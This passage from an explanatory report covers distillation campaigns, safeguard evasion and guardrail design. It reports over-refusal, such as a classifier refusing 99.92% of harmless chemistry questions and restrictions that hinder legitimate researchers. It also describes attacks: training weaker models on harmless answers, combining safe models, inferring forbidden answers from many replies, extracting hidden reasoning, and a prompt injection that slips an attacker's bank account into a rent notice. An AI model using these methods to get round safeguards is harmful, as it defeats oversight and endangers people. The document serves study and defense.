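The researchers point out that the student learned more from Claude 4 Opus's harmless answers, at 71.1%, than from the older model's harmful ones. This shows how quickly better teachers can outweigh the benefit of safeguards. Safeguards still help, since the student would presumably have learned even more from the newer model's harmful answers. The comparison also leaves out their most direct benefit. Without safeguards on the commercial model, people could ask it the hazardous questions directly and would not need to train a weaker student.

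### A teacher behind strict classifiers

The researchers repeated the experiment with a Claude system whose classifiers had allowed few broad jailbreaks in thousands of hours of attempts. The system refused 99.92% of their harmless chemistry questions. It even refused to name the easiest and safest chemical to make.

The researchers then changed their questions and got 4,035 usable answers, all harmless. Llama 3.3 70B recovered 49.0% of the gap after training on these, compared with 47.2% after training on answers from a similar system without the classifiers. The two sets of questions differed, so the small advantage for the guarded system means little. The classifiers had blocked a great deal of ordinary chemistry but provided almost no protection against this method.

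Refusals were of some use to the people collecting answers only at this point in the study, because they showed that the original questions would not work. But at a refusal rate of 99.92%, a few dozen attempts would have shown that. The researchers did not need to know exactly where the boundary lay, and they discarded the refusals before training.

### Combining models that are each safe

A person can also exploit a safeguarded model without training anything. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies harmful tasks that contain a difficult but harmless part and an easy but harmful part. A strong model can do the difficult part without breaking its rules, and a weak model that rarely refuses can do the rest.

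In a programming test, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time, while neither succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone. Claude failed because it refused, and Llama because it wasn't capable enough. Splitting the task into parts and giving them all to the same model hardly helped, so the gain came from combining the two models.

The size of the gain depended on the weak model. Pairing with Claude 3 Opus raised Llama 2 13B's success rate from 0% to only 4%, but it raised Mistral 7B's from 24% to 50%. GPT-4 judged the results and another model had written the tasks, so the exact rates might differ in real use. Jones and colleagues also did not try hard to jailbreak Claude, and a jailbreak might have worked better than combining models on some tasks.

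Their results still expose a problem with testing models one at a time. They tested all 15 pairings of three strong models with five weak ones. If 200 suitable open-weight models exist, a company that releases one new strong model creates 200 new pairs, and each later open-weight release adds another. Jones and colleagues therefore argue that developers should keep testing a model in combination with the others available for as long as they offer it.

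The provider can close the account of someone who combines models and so stop them, because they need the strong model for every new task, but someone who has already trained a student can keep using it without the teacher.

### Restricting whole subjects

If harmless answers help the student, a provider could stop giving them in the most sensitive subjects. Anthropic came close to this with Claude Fable 5, which at launch passed most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The company had previously blocked only a narrow set of requests about biological weapons and was no longer sure this was enough. Its stated reasons were the threat from well-resourced attackers and the models' growing ability to do scientific work, rather than the risk of training on harmless answers. But the restriction also limits what someone collecting training data can get from the strongest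 model.

Sending a collector's questions to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, probably limits this kind of learning less than one might expect. Opus 4.8 is several releases newer than Claude 4 Opus, whose harmless answers were enough for a PGR of 71.1%. The collector therefore still has a good teacher, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards intervene.

Such restrictions hinder honest users, because the same research can serve good and bad ends. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that came from work on toxic components of snake venom. In August 2026, the company changed its biology classifier so that it sent about 85% fewer requests to a weaker model, mainly to help people with health and educational questions. Professional biology research and drug development remained restricted.

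Kaunismaa and colleagues' results on different subjects suggest that a provider might need to restrict only the subjects closest to the danger. They consider this somewhat promising for defenders. But chemistry students and manufacturers may need those subjects, and a narrow restriction would have to cover every harmless topic that teaches the same skills. The strict classifiers did not cover them all, even though they refused nearly every direct question about chemistry.

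### Deciding who may ask

Another option is to check the person instead of the question. The questions in Kaunismaa and colleagues' study were harmless, so reading them individually would reveal little about why someone was collecting the answers. The researchers suggest "Know Your Customer" checks, which banks use to verify their clients' identities, and limiting advanced scientific help to people the AI company has vetted.

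Anthropic and OpenAI now do something similar in the life sciences. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a verification program, developed with the US government, that gives professionals access to Claude Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of Fable 5.1. OpenAI opened its specialized life-sciences model to eligible organizations worldwide in September 2026, according to its *Introducing GPT-Rosalind*. Through *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI also offers vetted organizations its mainline models for biological work, and asks applicants about their organization and what they plan to do.

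Vetting lets a company keep strict rules for the public without shutting out every scientist. It works less well for people outside established institutions, such as independent researchers or small laboratories abroad. OpenAI restricts another of its life-science programs to selected institutions that have service agreements with it, and acknowledges that its standard safeguards can obstruct legitimate research. A vetted user could also share answers with others or lose control of their account.

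Companies can also look for patterns across many requests. Anthropic initially required 30 days of data retention for Fable 5, partly to help detect attacks of this kind. Business customers were concerned about privacy, and in September Anthropic said that eligible customers could use the model without any retention until Anthropic had a system that stored the data under the customers' control.

None of this prevents a collector from using a different teacher. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) estimates that open-weight models are less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A collector could download an open-weight model and use it as the teacher, with no provider to vet them or watch their requests. Vetted access can therefore mainly protect the lead that closed models still have.

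### Protecting the student

Developers of open-weight models can test how dangerous a model could become before they release it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports such a test of OpenAI's gpt-oss. The researchers fine-tuned the model for harmful uses. Its capabilities improved, especially in biology, but on average stayed below those of OpenAI's o3. They concluded that releasing it might add some biological risk without significantly advancing what the most capable models could already do.

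A test like this can go out of date even though the released weights never change. Testing Llama 3.3 70B with only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers would have given a PGR of 38.8%, but a later teacher raised it to 71.1%. Kaunismaa and colleagues therefore advise developers to allow for future teachers, but nobody can measure the effect of a model that doesn't exist yet. A developer could leave a safety margin, but might then withhold models that would have been safe.

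Filtering a student's pretraining data might provide longer-lasting protection. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood training on roughly 30 times as much text as Kaunismaa and colleagues collected from their teacher. The teacher's small amount of text may have been enough in chemistry because the students already had much of the necessary knowledge and learned to use it better. If so, a filtered student should gain less from the same answers.

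That explanation is untested. A teacher's well-chosen answers might also restore missing knowledge more efficiently than ordinary scientific text. Kaunismaa and colleagues don't know whether their method would work in biology, which they expect to depend more on factual knowledge. Training a filtered and an unfiltered version of the same student on one teacher's harmless answers would help answer both questions.

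## The distillation campaigns against US laboratories

The campaigns that US companies have reported since February 2026 involved millions of a teacher's answers, compared with the thousands that Kaunismaa and colleagues used. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes to three Chinese companies more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that run large networks of fake accounts.

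| Company | Exchanges | What it sought from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe text on political subjects |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Individual requests could look ordinary. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for expert data analysis, which revealed the campaign only because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The company says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and when Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic's post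 describes this evidence but doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders have to take the attribution largely on trust.

### The one request for ways of declining

DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were under 1% of the total, but they include the only part of these campaigns that concerned how a model declines to answer. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from these subjects. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the exchanges were of this kind, and it doesn't make clear whether Claude reworded the questions or answered them.

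Either way, DeepSeek was harvesting text that Claude wrote on instruction, not Claude's own refusals. Rao and colleagues similarly instructed a model to refuse for WildGuardMix. No one can learn where Claude's limits lie from such text. DeepSeek would also have been adding a guardrail to its student rather than removing one. The text could teach a student to give stock official answers like those that Perplexity trained out of R1 to make R1 1776, though there is no evidence that R1 learned them from Claude.

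### The larger totals of September

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five. The daily averages below are totals divided by the number of days, counting May to July as 92 days.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
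| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Not every exchange became training data. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its replies as their own models' work. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. But the totals leave out traffic that Anthropic failed to notice, and they may also miss transcripts that companies bought from resellers, as SenseTime did.

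Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, first tried to collect cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable, but Fable's safeguards got in the way. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. Opus 4.6 mainly graded the other model's work. Zhipu evidently used Fable's resistance only to decide which teacher to avoid. This is a much cruder use of refusals than mapping a boundary, and it did not remove a student's guardrail.

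### The official advisory, OpenAI's account and China's reply

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI backed the companies in a joint advisory on distillation campaigns (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. It describes the extraction of billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The advisory lists nine kinds of knowledge and ability that DeepSeek collected, including legal work, creative writing and agentic functions, but none concerns refusals.

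The agencies conclude from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' development work, but scale only shows how much the companies wanted the data and doesn't measure how much it helped them. Some of the advisory's dates are also wrong. It states that DeepSeek collected data from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September.

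Google and OpenAI have also reported campaigns against their models. In February, The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* described one that sent Gemini more than 100,000 requests, and a memo in which OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek was using disguised methods to copy American models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 30, describes an effort that began in early July to extract its models' protected reasoning, the record a model keeps while working through a task. The operators got the reasoning by manipulating their own exchanges with the models, without breaking encryption or accessing stored conversations. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI tied parts of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered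 no hard evidence.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US allegations on September 9. It said that they lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a widely used, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. DeepSeek had already rebutted an earlier round of accusations in 2025. Anthropic and the US agencies both call distillation legitimate in itself. Their complaint is about fake accounts and evaded restrictions, and the public has heard mostly their side of that dispute.

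### Do distilled models lack guardrails?

Anthropic has made different claims about safeguards in distilled models. In February, it wrote that these models were "unlikely to retain" safeguards, and in September that safeguards "do not transfer". In October, it wrote in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that companies had released such models "without proportionally robust safeguards". The first two statements are about what happens in training, while the third is about what developers chose to do. OpenAI made a claim like the first two in November, arguing that distillation copies a model's abilities but loses its guardrails, according to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a report on the company's announcement by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

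Safeguards do largely fail to transfer, which is unsurprising. The campaigns collected code, tool use and reasoning, which contain few refusals for a student to learn from. The laboratory tests of inheritance support this, and distillation does not copy the teacher's classifiers at all. But American developers also have to train refusals into each new model. Whether a distilled model refuses harmful requests when released therefore depends mainly on what its developer does after distillation.

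R1's political limits show that developers accused of distillation can build guardrails, but whether they build them against dangerous uses seems to vary by model. RefusalBench, the independent test that used protein-design requests, included models from two of the accused companies. DeepSeek R1 refused almost nothing, which fits Anthropic's complaint. But Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 refused more than any other model, including those from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the model that refused least came from Meta, an American company.

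Kimi's result does not make it the safest model. A third of the requests involved the least dangerous source in their group, and to reach 94.6% overall, Kimi must have refused at least 84% of those. A model that refuses nearly everything on a subject may have a crude guardrail, and the test did not cover hacking or other dangers. Moonshot was also passing some customers' requests to Claude, so anyone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service may sometimes have been testing Claude. Tests on downloaded weights avoid this problem. Even so, anyone who claims that distilled models in general lack safeguards has to account for Kimi's result.

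The remaining explanation is that users remove the guardrails after release. Many of the accused companies' models are open-weight, and when Hossain and colleagues tampered with 21 open-weight models, all of them became highly compliant with harmful requests. Meta's Llama models were as vulnerable as Alibaba's Qwen. Releasing a model's weights creates this weakness, whatever the model learned from and however carefully it was trained.

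Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Ordinary safety training can replace guardrails that failed to transfer. If developers skip that training, governments or customers would have to press them to do it. Only withholding the weights or keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model would help against users who strip the guardrails out. Blocking distillation does none of these things, but it may leave the student less capable, which matters because a weak guardrail is more dangerous on a stronger model. Anthropic reports from its own research that distillation can help a student acquire dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects, much as Kaunismaa and colleagues found in chemistry.

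To isolate the effect of distillation, researchers could train one copy of a student on a teacher's answers and another on material of similar quality from elsewhere, give both the same safety training, and compare what they refuse. If the distilled copy still refused less, distillation would have done damage that normal safety training doesn't repair.

### The case against alarm

*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that the fear of distillation goes beyond what the evidence supports. Part of the argument is legal. A distiller never obtains the teacher's weights or source code, so "model theft" is a misnomer. US copyright doesn't protect text that a model wrote without enough human authorship, and the companies haven't alleged patent infringement. Trade secret law covers only information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and anyone with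 an account can get the teacher's ordinary replies.

Using false identities and proxies to regain access after a company has cut it off may well be illegal. Sokhansanj wants the government to prosecute this under computer-fraud law and make it easier for companies to share information about it. New property rights in model outputs would mostly protect the leading companies from competition. Those companies have benefited from open-source software, published research and their users' data. They also distill each other's models. Elon Musk acknowledged in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said that AI companies generally do this.

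The trade secret argument has weakened since Sokhansanj made it in July. Sokhansanj acknowledged that the case would be different if distillers could get full hidden reasoning, but found no evidence that they could. By the end of September, both Anthropic and OpenAI had reported campaigns that extracted this reasoning.

Sokhansanj also argues that nobody knows how much distillation contributes to the strength of Chinese models. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* also treats the size of that contribution as the core question. In Anthropic's February figures, DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges than Moonshot or MiniMax, yet DeepSeek makes some of China's most powerful models. Sokhansanj suggests that DeepSeek's distillation may have been closer to ordinary industry practice.

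The September figures make DeepSeek a poorer example, because its traffic in two weeks of July 2026 was about 80 times the February total. The advisory adds that DeepSeek also drew on GPT, Gemini and Grok, which Anthropic's count leaves out. But the July traffic can't explain the quality of models DeepSeek released earlier, and part of it was customers' requests passing through. The broader point still holds, because a count of exchanges doesn't measure how much a model improved.

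Sokhansanj suggests that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, study whether distillation improves dangerous capabilities, whether it "transfers or strips away safeguards", and whether open-weight models already provide the same help. If the risk proves serious, Sokhansanj would accept stronger measures. Kaunismaa and colleagues' chemistry results partly answer the question about capabilities and are a reason to take the risk seriously. The question about safeguards is more open than the companies' statements suggest.

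### What the defenses achieve and cost

Anthropic announced in October that, on early evidence, new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a narrower version, in which the same reduction applies to "the number of reasoning tokens extracted". The figure therefore describes Claude's hidden reasoning. It doesn't show that distillers collect fewer ordinary answers, or that refusals, which the service displays to every user, have become harder to collect. It also presumably covers only the distillers Anthropic can identify.

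Anthropic concentrates on the reasoning because it is better training material than what users see. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that in the company's own comparison, models trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while those trained on summaries scored 71.8%. 新智元 reports that OpenAI made a similar comparison with cybersecurity tests, where students trained on the raw reasoning also generally did better.

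Anthropic's defense has three layers, according to 许. The company restricts what accounts can do with the reasoning, runs a classifier that blocks attempts to extract it, and discourages repeated attempts. Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits, and since September 24 the company has again charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some of them less than two hours after they began an attack.

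The defenses also affect legitimate users. Some developers have to update software that works with Claude, and customers still pay for requests that the classifier blocks by mistake. Anthropic puts the false positive rate below 0.1%, but the share of blocked requests that are legitimate also depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an extraction attempt and the classifier catches 95% of them. Out of a million requests, it would block 950 attempts and, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, 999 legitimate requests. More than half of the blocked requests would be mistakes, although only 1 in 1,000 legitimate requests would be blocked.

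Anthropic gave up what it calls meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens' worth of traffic from paying distillers. The company admits that doing nothing would have been easier, and urges other providers to build similar defenses because distillers can otherwise move to a less protected model. Zhipu had already made such a switch when Fable proved too difficult to distill.

OpenAI relies heavily on bans. 新智元 reports that OpenAI removes thousands and sometimes tens of thousands of accounts in a week, taking down whole networks at once. OpenAI has also used six AI models to attack its own defenses in internal tests. Banning a network can cut off customers who aren't distilling, because resellers mix those customers' requests with distillation traffic, though the customers may themselves be evading OpenAI's restrictions.

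The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory recommends that companies detect distillation, share intelligence with each other, and subtly alter their replies to suspected distillers to make the data less valuable. Altered replies could waste a distiller's money for months. They would also be worse than a refusal for a wrongly suspected customer, such as a researcher running thousands of test questions, who would have no way of knowing that the answers were degraded.

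### When the student keeps training

Altered replies may not do lasting damage either. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier studies judged a defense by testing the student right after distillation. A company building a competitive model would probably then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers to each problem and training favors the correct ones.

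Javaheri and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling, which changes a teacher's outputs so that students learn less from them. At the three strengths tested, it also lowered the teacher's own performance on mathematics problems by 10%, 30% and 86%. Directly after distillation, students trained on the altered outputs scored lower than a student trained on normal ones. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two weaker settings had almost caught up. They also did better than a model trained only with reinforcement learning, so the altered outputs still helped. The strongest setting did lasting damage to the student, but mainly because the teacher had become so bad. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss in the teacher's performance would be too much for a commercial service.

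Reinforcement learning can undo the damage because it needs only an occasional success. Suppose the defense cuts a student's chance of solving a problem from 10% to 2%. If the student writes 50 answers, the chance that at least one is correct is still 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64%. Training then makes answers like that one more likely. To prevent this, a defense would have to make correct answers so rare that even many attempts would seldom produce one, which is hard to do without ruining the teacher's answers for everyone.

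Showing users only a summary of the reasoning has the same problem. In another experiment, students that learned from material based on summaries and final answers improved about as much after reinforcement learning as students that learned from full reasoning. The 8.6-point gap Anthropic found between full and summarized reasoning might therefore shrink if the students kept training. If it did, cutting the extraction of hidden reasoning by 99% would slow distillers much less than the figure suggests.

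These students were small, with at most three billion parameters, and worked on mathematics, where a program can check the answers. The result may be weaker for tasks that are harder to grade. Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of computing power, so a defense that forces a distiller to do more of it still has some value. Javaheri and colleagues expect examining requests in batches to work better than altering replies one at a time, because a researcher and a distiller may ask for the same proof, and leaving out steps would hurt both.

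## Can a model decline and reveal less?

Defenses against distillation can hide a model's reasoning, but the person who made a request has to see that it was refused. The developer can only choose what else the response includes.

Suppose the chess company's model declines to suggest a move against the Sicilian Defense. The user learns the model's decision not to answer. If the model adds that it never discusses the first ten moves of a game, the user also learns the reason and can ask about move eleven instead. If it replies that it can't reveal the club champion's plan to play the Alapin on Saturday, it has revealed protected content.

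A harvest consists mainly of the teacher's decisions to refuse or comply. A stated reason can save the collector many queries because it describes part of the boundary directly. Leaked protected content is of little use for mapping the boundary, but it can immediately hurt the people who needed it kept secret.

### Refusals that repeat the secret

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, studied AI models that handle trade documents containing protected details, such as the names of trading partners. They tested nine configurations, each a model and the software that runs it, five times on each of 20 tasks designed to draw out those details. In 52 of the 895 valid trials, a protected detail appeared in the final answer. In 27 of those 52, the model quoted the detail while declining the request.

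A test that only counts refusals would record those 27 trials as successes. The overall leak rate of 6% is also a poor estimate for any particular model, because three configurations never leaked and a few others produced most of the leaks.

Telling a model to keep a secret is therefore weak protection. Lee and Lee had more success with software that removed the protected fields before a document reached the model. In a related test, the fields reached the models in all 439 trials without this software and in none with it. The models completed 219 of 220 legitimate tasks either way. But the software checks only named fields, so protected details elsewhere, such as in a free-text remark, got through in all seven cases the researchers could score.

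This remedy suits facts that someone gives the model, such as a client's name. It can't remove what a model learned in training. The nearest equivalent for that knowledge is the data filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested.

### How small leaks add up

Most safety tests check whether a single reply breaks the rules. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes someone who collects many acceptable replies and infers a forbidden answer from them. The paper uses the term "inferential adversary" for this person, as opposed to someone who uses a jailbreak to force a forbidden reply.

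They measure leakage by how much more strongly the adversary believes the right answer afterwards. If the adversary gives that answer a probability of *p* before the exchange and *q* after it, the leakage is

*q* log(*q*/*p*).

A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, but the second still leaves the adversary almost certain to be wrong. Multiplying by *q* gives the second rise less weight. With natural logarithms, the first counts as 1.98 and the second as 0.02.

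To test the idea, Glukhov and colleagues had a small model seek answers to multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry from a larger model behind a safety filter. When the small model was Mistral 7B, average leakage on biology was 0.95 with harmless-looking subquestions and 0.43 with a standard jailbreak method. On chemistry it was 0.48 and 0.32, a difference that could be due to chance. With Llama 3.1 8B, the subquestions leaked about twice as much as the jailbreak on both subjects. The filter also flagged the subquestions less often, averaging at most 0.34 flagged exchanges per attack, compared with up to 2.07 for the jailbreak. An attack typically took six exchanges.

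To guarantee safety against such a person, the provider has to limit the expected leakage over all the replies they can collect, whatever they ask and whatever they already believe. If each reply leaks at most *ε* on average, then *k* replies leak at most

*kε* + *D*,

where *D* accounts for dependence between the replies and is zero if they are independent. The more replies a person can collect, the less each one may reveal.

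Glukhov and colleagues describe one way to meet such a limit. The system gives its real reply with probability *t* and otherwise returns a blank. If *M* is the most that any single reply could be expected to leak, then *t* is *ε*/*M*, or 1 if that is smaller. This gets expensive quickly:

1. Suppose *M* is 0.5, and the provider will accept a total leakage of 1 over 100 independent replies.
2. Each reply may then leak 0.01 on average.
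3. The probability of a real reply is 0.01/0.5, or 2%.
4. An honest user also gets a real reply only 2% of the time, so the system is 2% as useful as before.

The blanks reveal nothing because the system returns them at random, whatever the user asked. An ordinary refusal depends on the request, which makes it useful as a guardrail but also informative.

Glukhov and colleagues also prove that every method of meeting the limit makes the model somewhat less useful. The loss is greatest for people who want the same knowledge as the adversary. A toxicology student would lose a lot, while someone who wants help with a poem need not lose anything. A provider could therefore apply the limit only to sensitive subjects.

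The theory describes the trade-off, but a provider could hardly use it to choose settings. Nobody knows how to calculate *M* for a real chat model, because it depends on the worst possible question from the worst possible adversary. The provider would also need to know *k*, which is difficult when one collector may control thousands of accounts. And the theory concerns leaks of dangerous knowledge, which come mostly from answers. A model could protect the boundary itself to the same standard only by making its refusals almost independent of what people ask.

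### Why random refusals hide little

A provider might try a milder form of randomness, in which each reply shows the model's true decision 80% of the time and the opposite decision otherwise. A collector can get around this by repeating the question. If the replies are independent, the majority of three is right 89.6% of the time and the majority of five 94.2%. For eleven replies, the chance that at least six show the true decision is

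Σ<sub>*j*=6</sub><sup>11</sup> C(11, *j*) × 0.8<sup>*j*</sup> × 0.2<sup>11−*j*</sup> ≈ 0.988,

where C(11, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* replies out of eleven. Eleven questions therefore give the right label about 99% of the time.

No provider could use this scheme, because the model would answer one in five of the harmful requests it should refuse. A realistic version would only add refusals, declining all harmful requests and a random fifth of harmless ones. This hides even less, because a single answer proves that the model allows the request, and a harmless request is refused three times in a row only 0.8% of the time. An attacker can now learn whether a request is allowed by asking three times instead of eleven, while honest users are still refused a fifth of the time.

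The system could instead fix its random choice for each wording, so that repeating a question always gives the same result. But the collector could then reword the question to get a new random choice. A surrogate trained on many similar requests would also average out some of the noise automatically. Careful collectors already have to repeat questions near the boundary, because models respond inconsistently there.

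### Messages that an attacker also reads

Withholding the reason for a refusal is more practical than obscuring the decision, but it can leave honest users stuck. The problem is worst for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as sending email or moving money. If a guardrail blocks one step without explanation, the agent may abandon the whole task.

*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) looks for guardrail messages that help an agent without helping an attacker. In the paper's setting, the guardrail checks each action before the agent carries it out. The attacker can read every message from the guardrail and insert text into what the agent reads.

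In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to read a notice from the landlord and adjust the rent payment. The rent is rising by €100, but an attacker has added a new bank account to the notice. The agent tries to change both the amount and the account, and the guardrail rejects the change. The table shows what might happen after each of three kinds of message.

| Kind of message | What the guardrail tells the agent | What the agent does | What the attacker gains |
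|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | The request can't go through as it stands | Gives up, leaving the rent unpaid at the new rate | Knowledge of the rejection only |
| Explanatory | A recipient must appear in at least two transaction records | Looks for a second record | A condition to satisfy, by forging a record |
| Grounded | The last payment was €1,100 to the old account, and the request covers only the amount | Changes only the amount | Nothing to forge |

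When the researchers ran a version of this case, the agent completed the rent increase in none of five attempts with the fixed message, but in four with grounded messages. In one of those four runs, the agent had mistaken a Spotify subscription for the rent, and the guardrail's message pointed it to the right payment.

They then compared the approaches on 474 scenarios in which the attacker adapted to each message. An attack or task counted as successful if any of five attempts succeeded.

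| Guardrail | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed under attack | Legitimate tasks completed with no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 73.8% | 81.8% |
| Fixed message | 30.3% | 58.6% | 70.9% |
| Explanations under hand-written rules | 39.3% | 60.1% | 71.5% |
| FORK | 31.1% | 68.4% | 77.9% |

Explanations raised attack success by 9 points and the agent's task completion by only 1.5 points, even though the hand-written rules were sensible. The rules required the guardrail to describe a problem that the agent could check, keep its detection methods secret, and never suggest a fix that an attacker could satisfy just by asserting something.

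FORK learns its messages by having a guardrail and an attacker, both language models, compete on 65 pairs of tasks. Each pair has a legitimate goal and a harmful goal in the same setting. After each round, the system revises a written list of lessons for one side, without changing either model's weights. With FORK's final guardrail, the completion rate for legitimate tasks under attack was 9.8 points higher than with the fixed message. Attack success was only 0.8 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance.

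A guardrail that enforces a confidential list, such as a list of approved destinations, may tell the user that the destination they named is not approved, but it should not confirm or deny any others. A long enough series of denials would reveal the list, much as harvested refusals reveal a boundary.

The attacker has to see the messages during practice. When Man and colleagues hid them, attacks on the resulting guardrail succeeded 39.5% of the time, about as often as with the hand-written rules. They trained each version only once, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

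Some of the harm from explanations may have another cause. On AgentDojo, an older test whose attacks are fixed in advance and can't respond to messages, attack success still rose from 1.2% to 2.7% when explanations were given. The increase may be due to chance, or an explanation may encourage the agent to keep trying when it should stop.

### Better decisions or better messages?

FORK changes both what the guardrail blocks and the message it sends the agent, so its advantage over the fixed message could come from either change. To separate their effects, Man and colleagues added the changes one at a time, now using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the guardrail.

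| | Fixed message, no lessons | Learned decisions, fixed message | Learned decisions and messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 22.8% | 22.6% | 22.1% |
| Attempts that recovered after a rejection | 38.5% | 58.1% | 79.2% |
| Legitimate tasks completed under attack | 64.0% | 60.1% | 86.1% |

Better decisions alone helped more attempts recover from a rejection, but the share of tasks completed fell by 3.9 points. The two measures can move in opposite directions because recovery is measured only on attempts that included a rejection, while a task counts as completed if any of its five attempts succeeds. Adding the learned messages then raised the share of completed tasks by 26 points. The messages therefore account for the whole gain in completed tasks, at least when the decisions are already good. Man and colleagues did not test learned messages without learned decisions.

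Neither change did much to stop attacks. Most of the protection came from the basic guardrail, which received a trusted copy of the user's request and could compare each action with it. In the larger comparison, that guardrail cut attack success from 95.0% to 30.3% with a fixed message and no lessons.

Chat services usually can't separate an honest user from an attacker in this way, because the person asking may be the attacker. In the rent case they are different people, so the guardrail can base its message on what the honest user asked for. Man and colleagues also tested 203 scenarios in which the requester was malicious. Attacks succeeded 14.7% to 34.6% of the time against FORK, compared with 40.6% to 73.1% against rival guardrails. But they did not compare message styles in these scenarios, and without honest requests, they could not measure whether the messages helped anyone.

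A blocked action also often leaves a legitimate alternative, such as raising the rent, while a chat request may be forbidden as a whole. The attackers in FORK wanted to get one harmful action through, not to record thousands of decisions, so the results don't show whether grounded messages make a boundary harder to map. But sensible rules for writing explanations were not enough in FORK, which gives chat developers a reason to test their own explanations on someone trying to exploit them.

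### Fixed refusals and safe completions

A stock apology reveals almost nothing beyond the decision to refuse. Its main weakness is that the decision may depend on superficial wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks material from a distance, but gave a one-line refusal when the same question was worded more suspiciously. A collector who compared the two replies would have found a gap in the guardrail.

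OpenAI's alternative, the safe completion, depends on whether the reply would be safe rather than on how the request sounds. Developers first train the model on examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, general guidance without operational details, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, each reply then gets a score from 0 to 1 for helpfulness (*h*) and another for safety (*s*), and the reward is

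*r* = *h* × *s*.

Suppose a full answer to a risky question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, which gives it a reward of 0. A bare apology scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. General guidance scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to give the guidance. A refusal can also get a good reward if it suggests useful alternatives, because these count as helpfulness.

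Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one to refuse and one to give safe completions, and kept the rest of the training the same. They tested both on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, with four replies to each. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use requests, which could serve good or bad ends, and about equally safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Its remaining failures were less severe, and its safe replies were more helpful. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained this way, showed similar advantages over o3, although those two models differ in many other ways.

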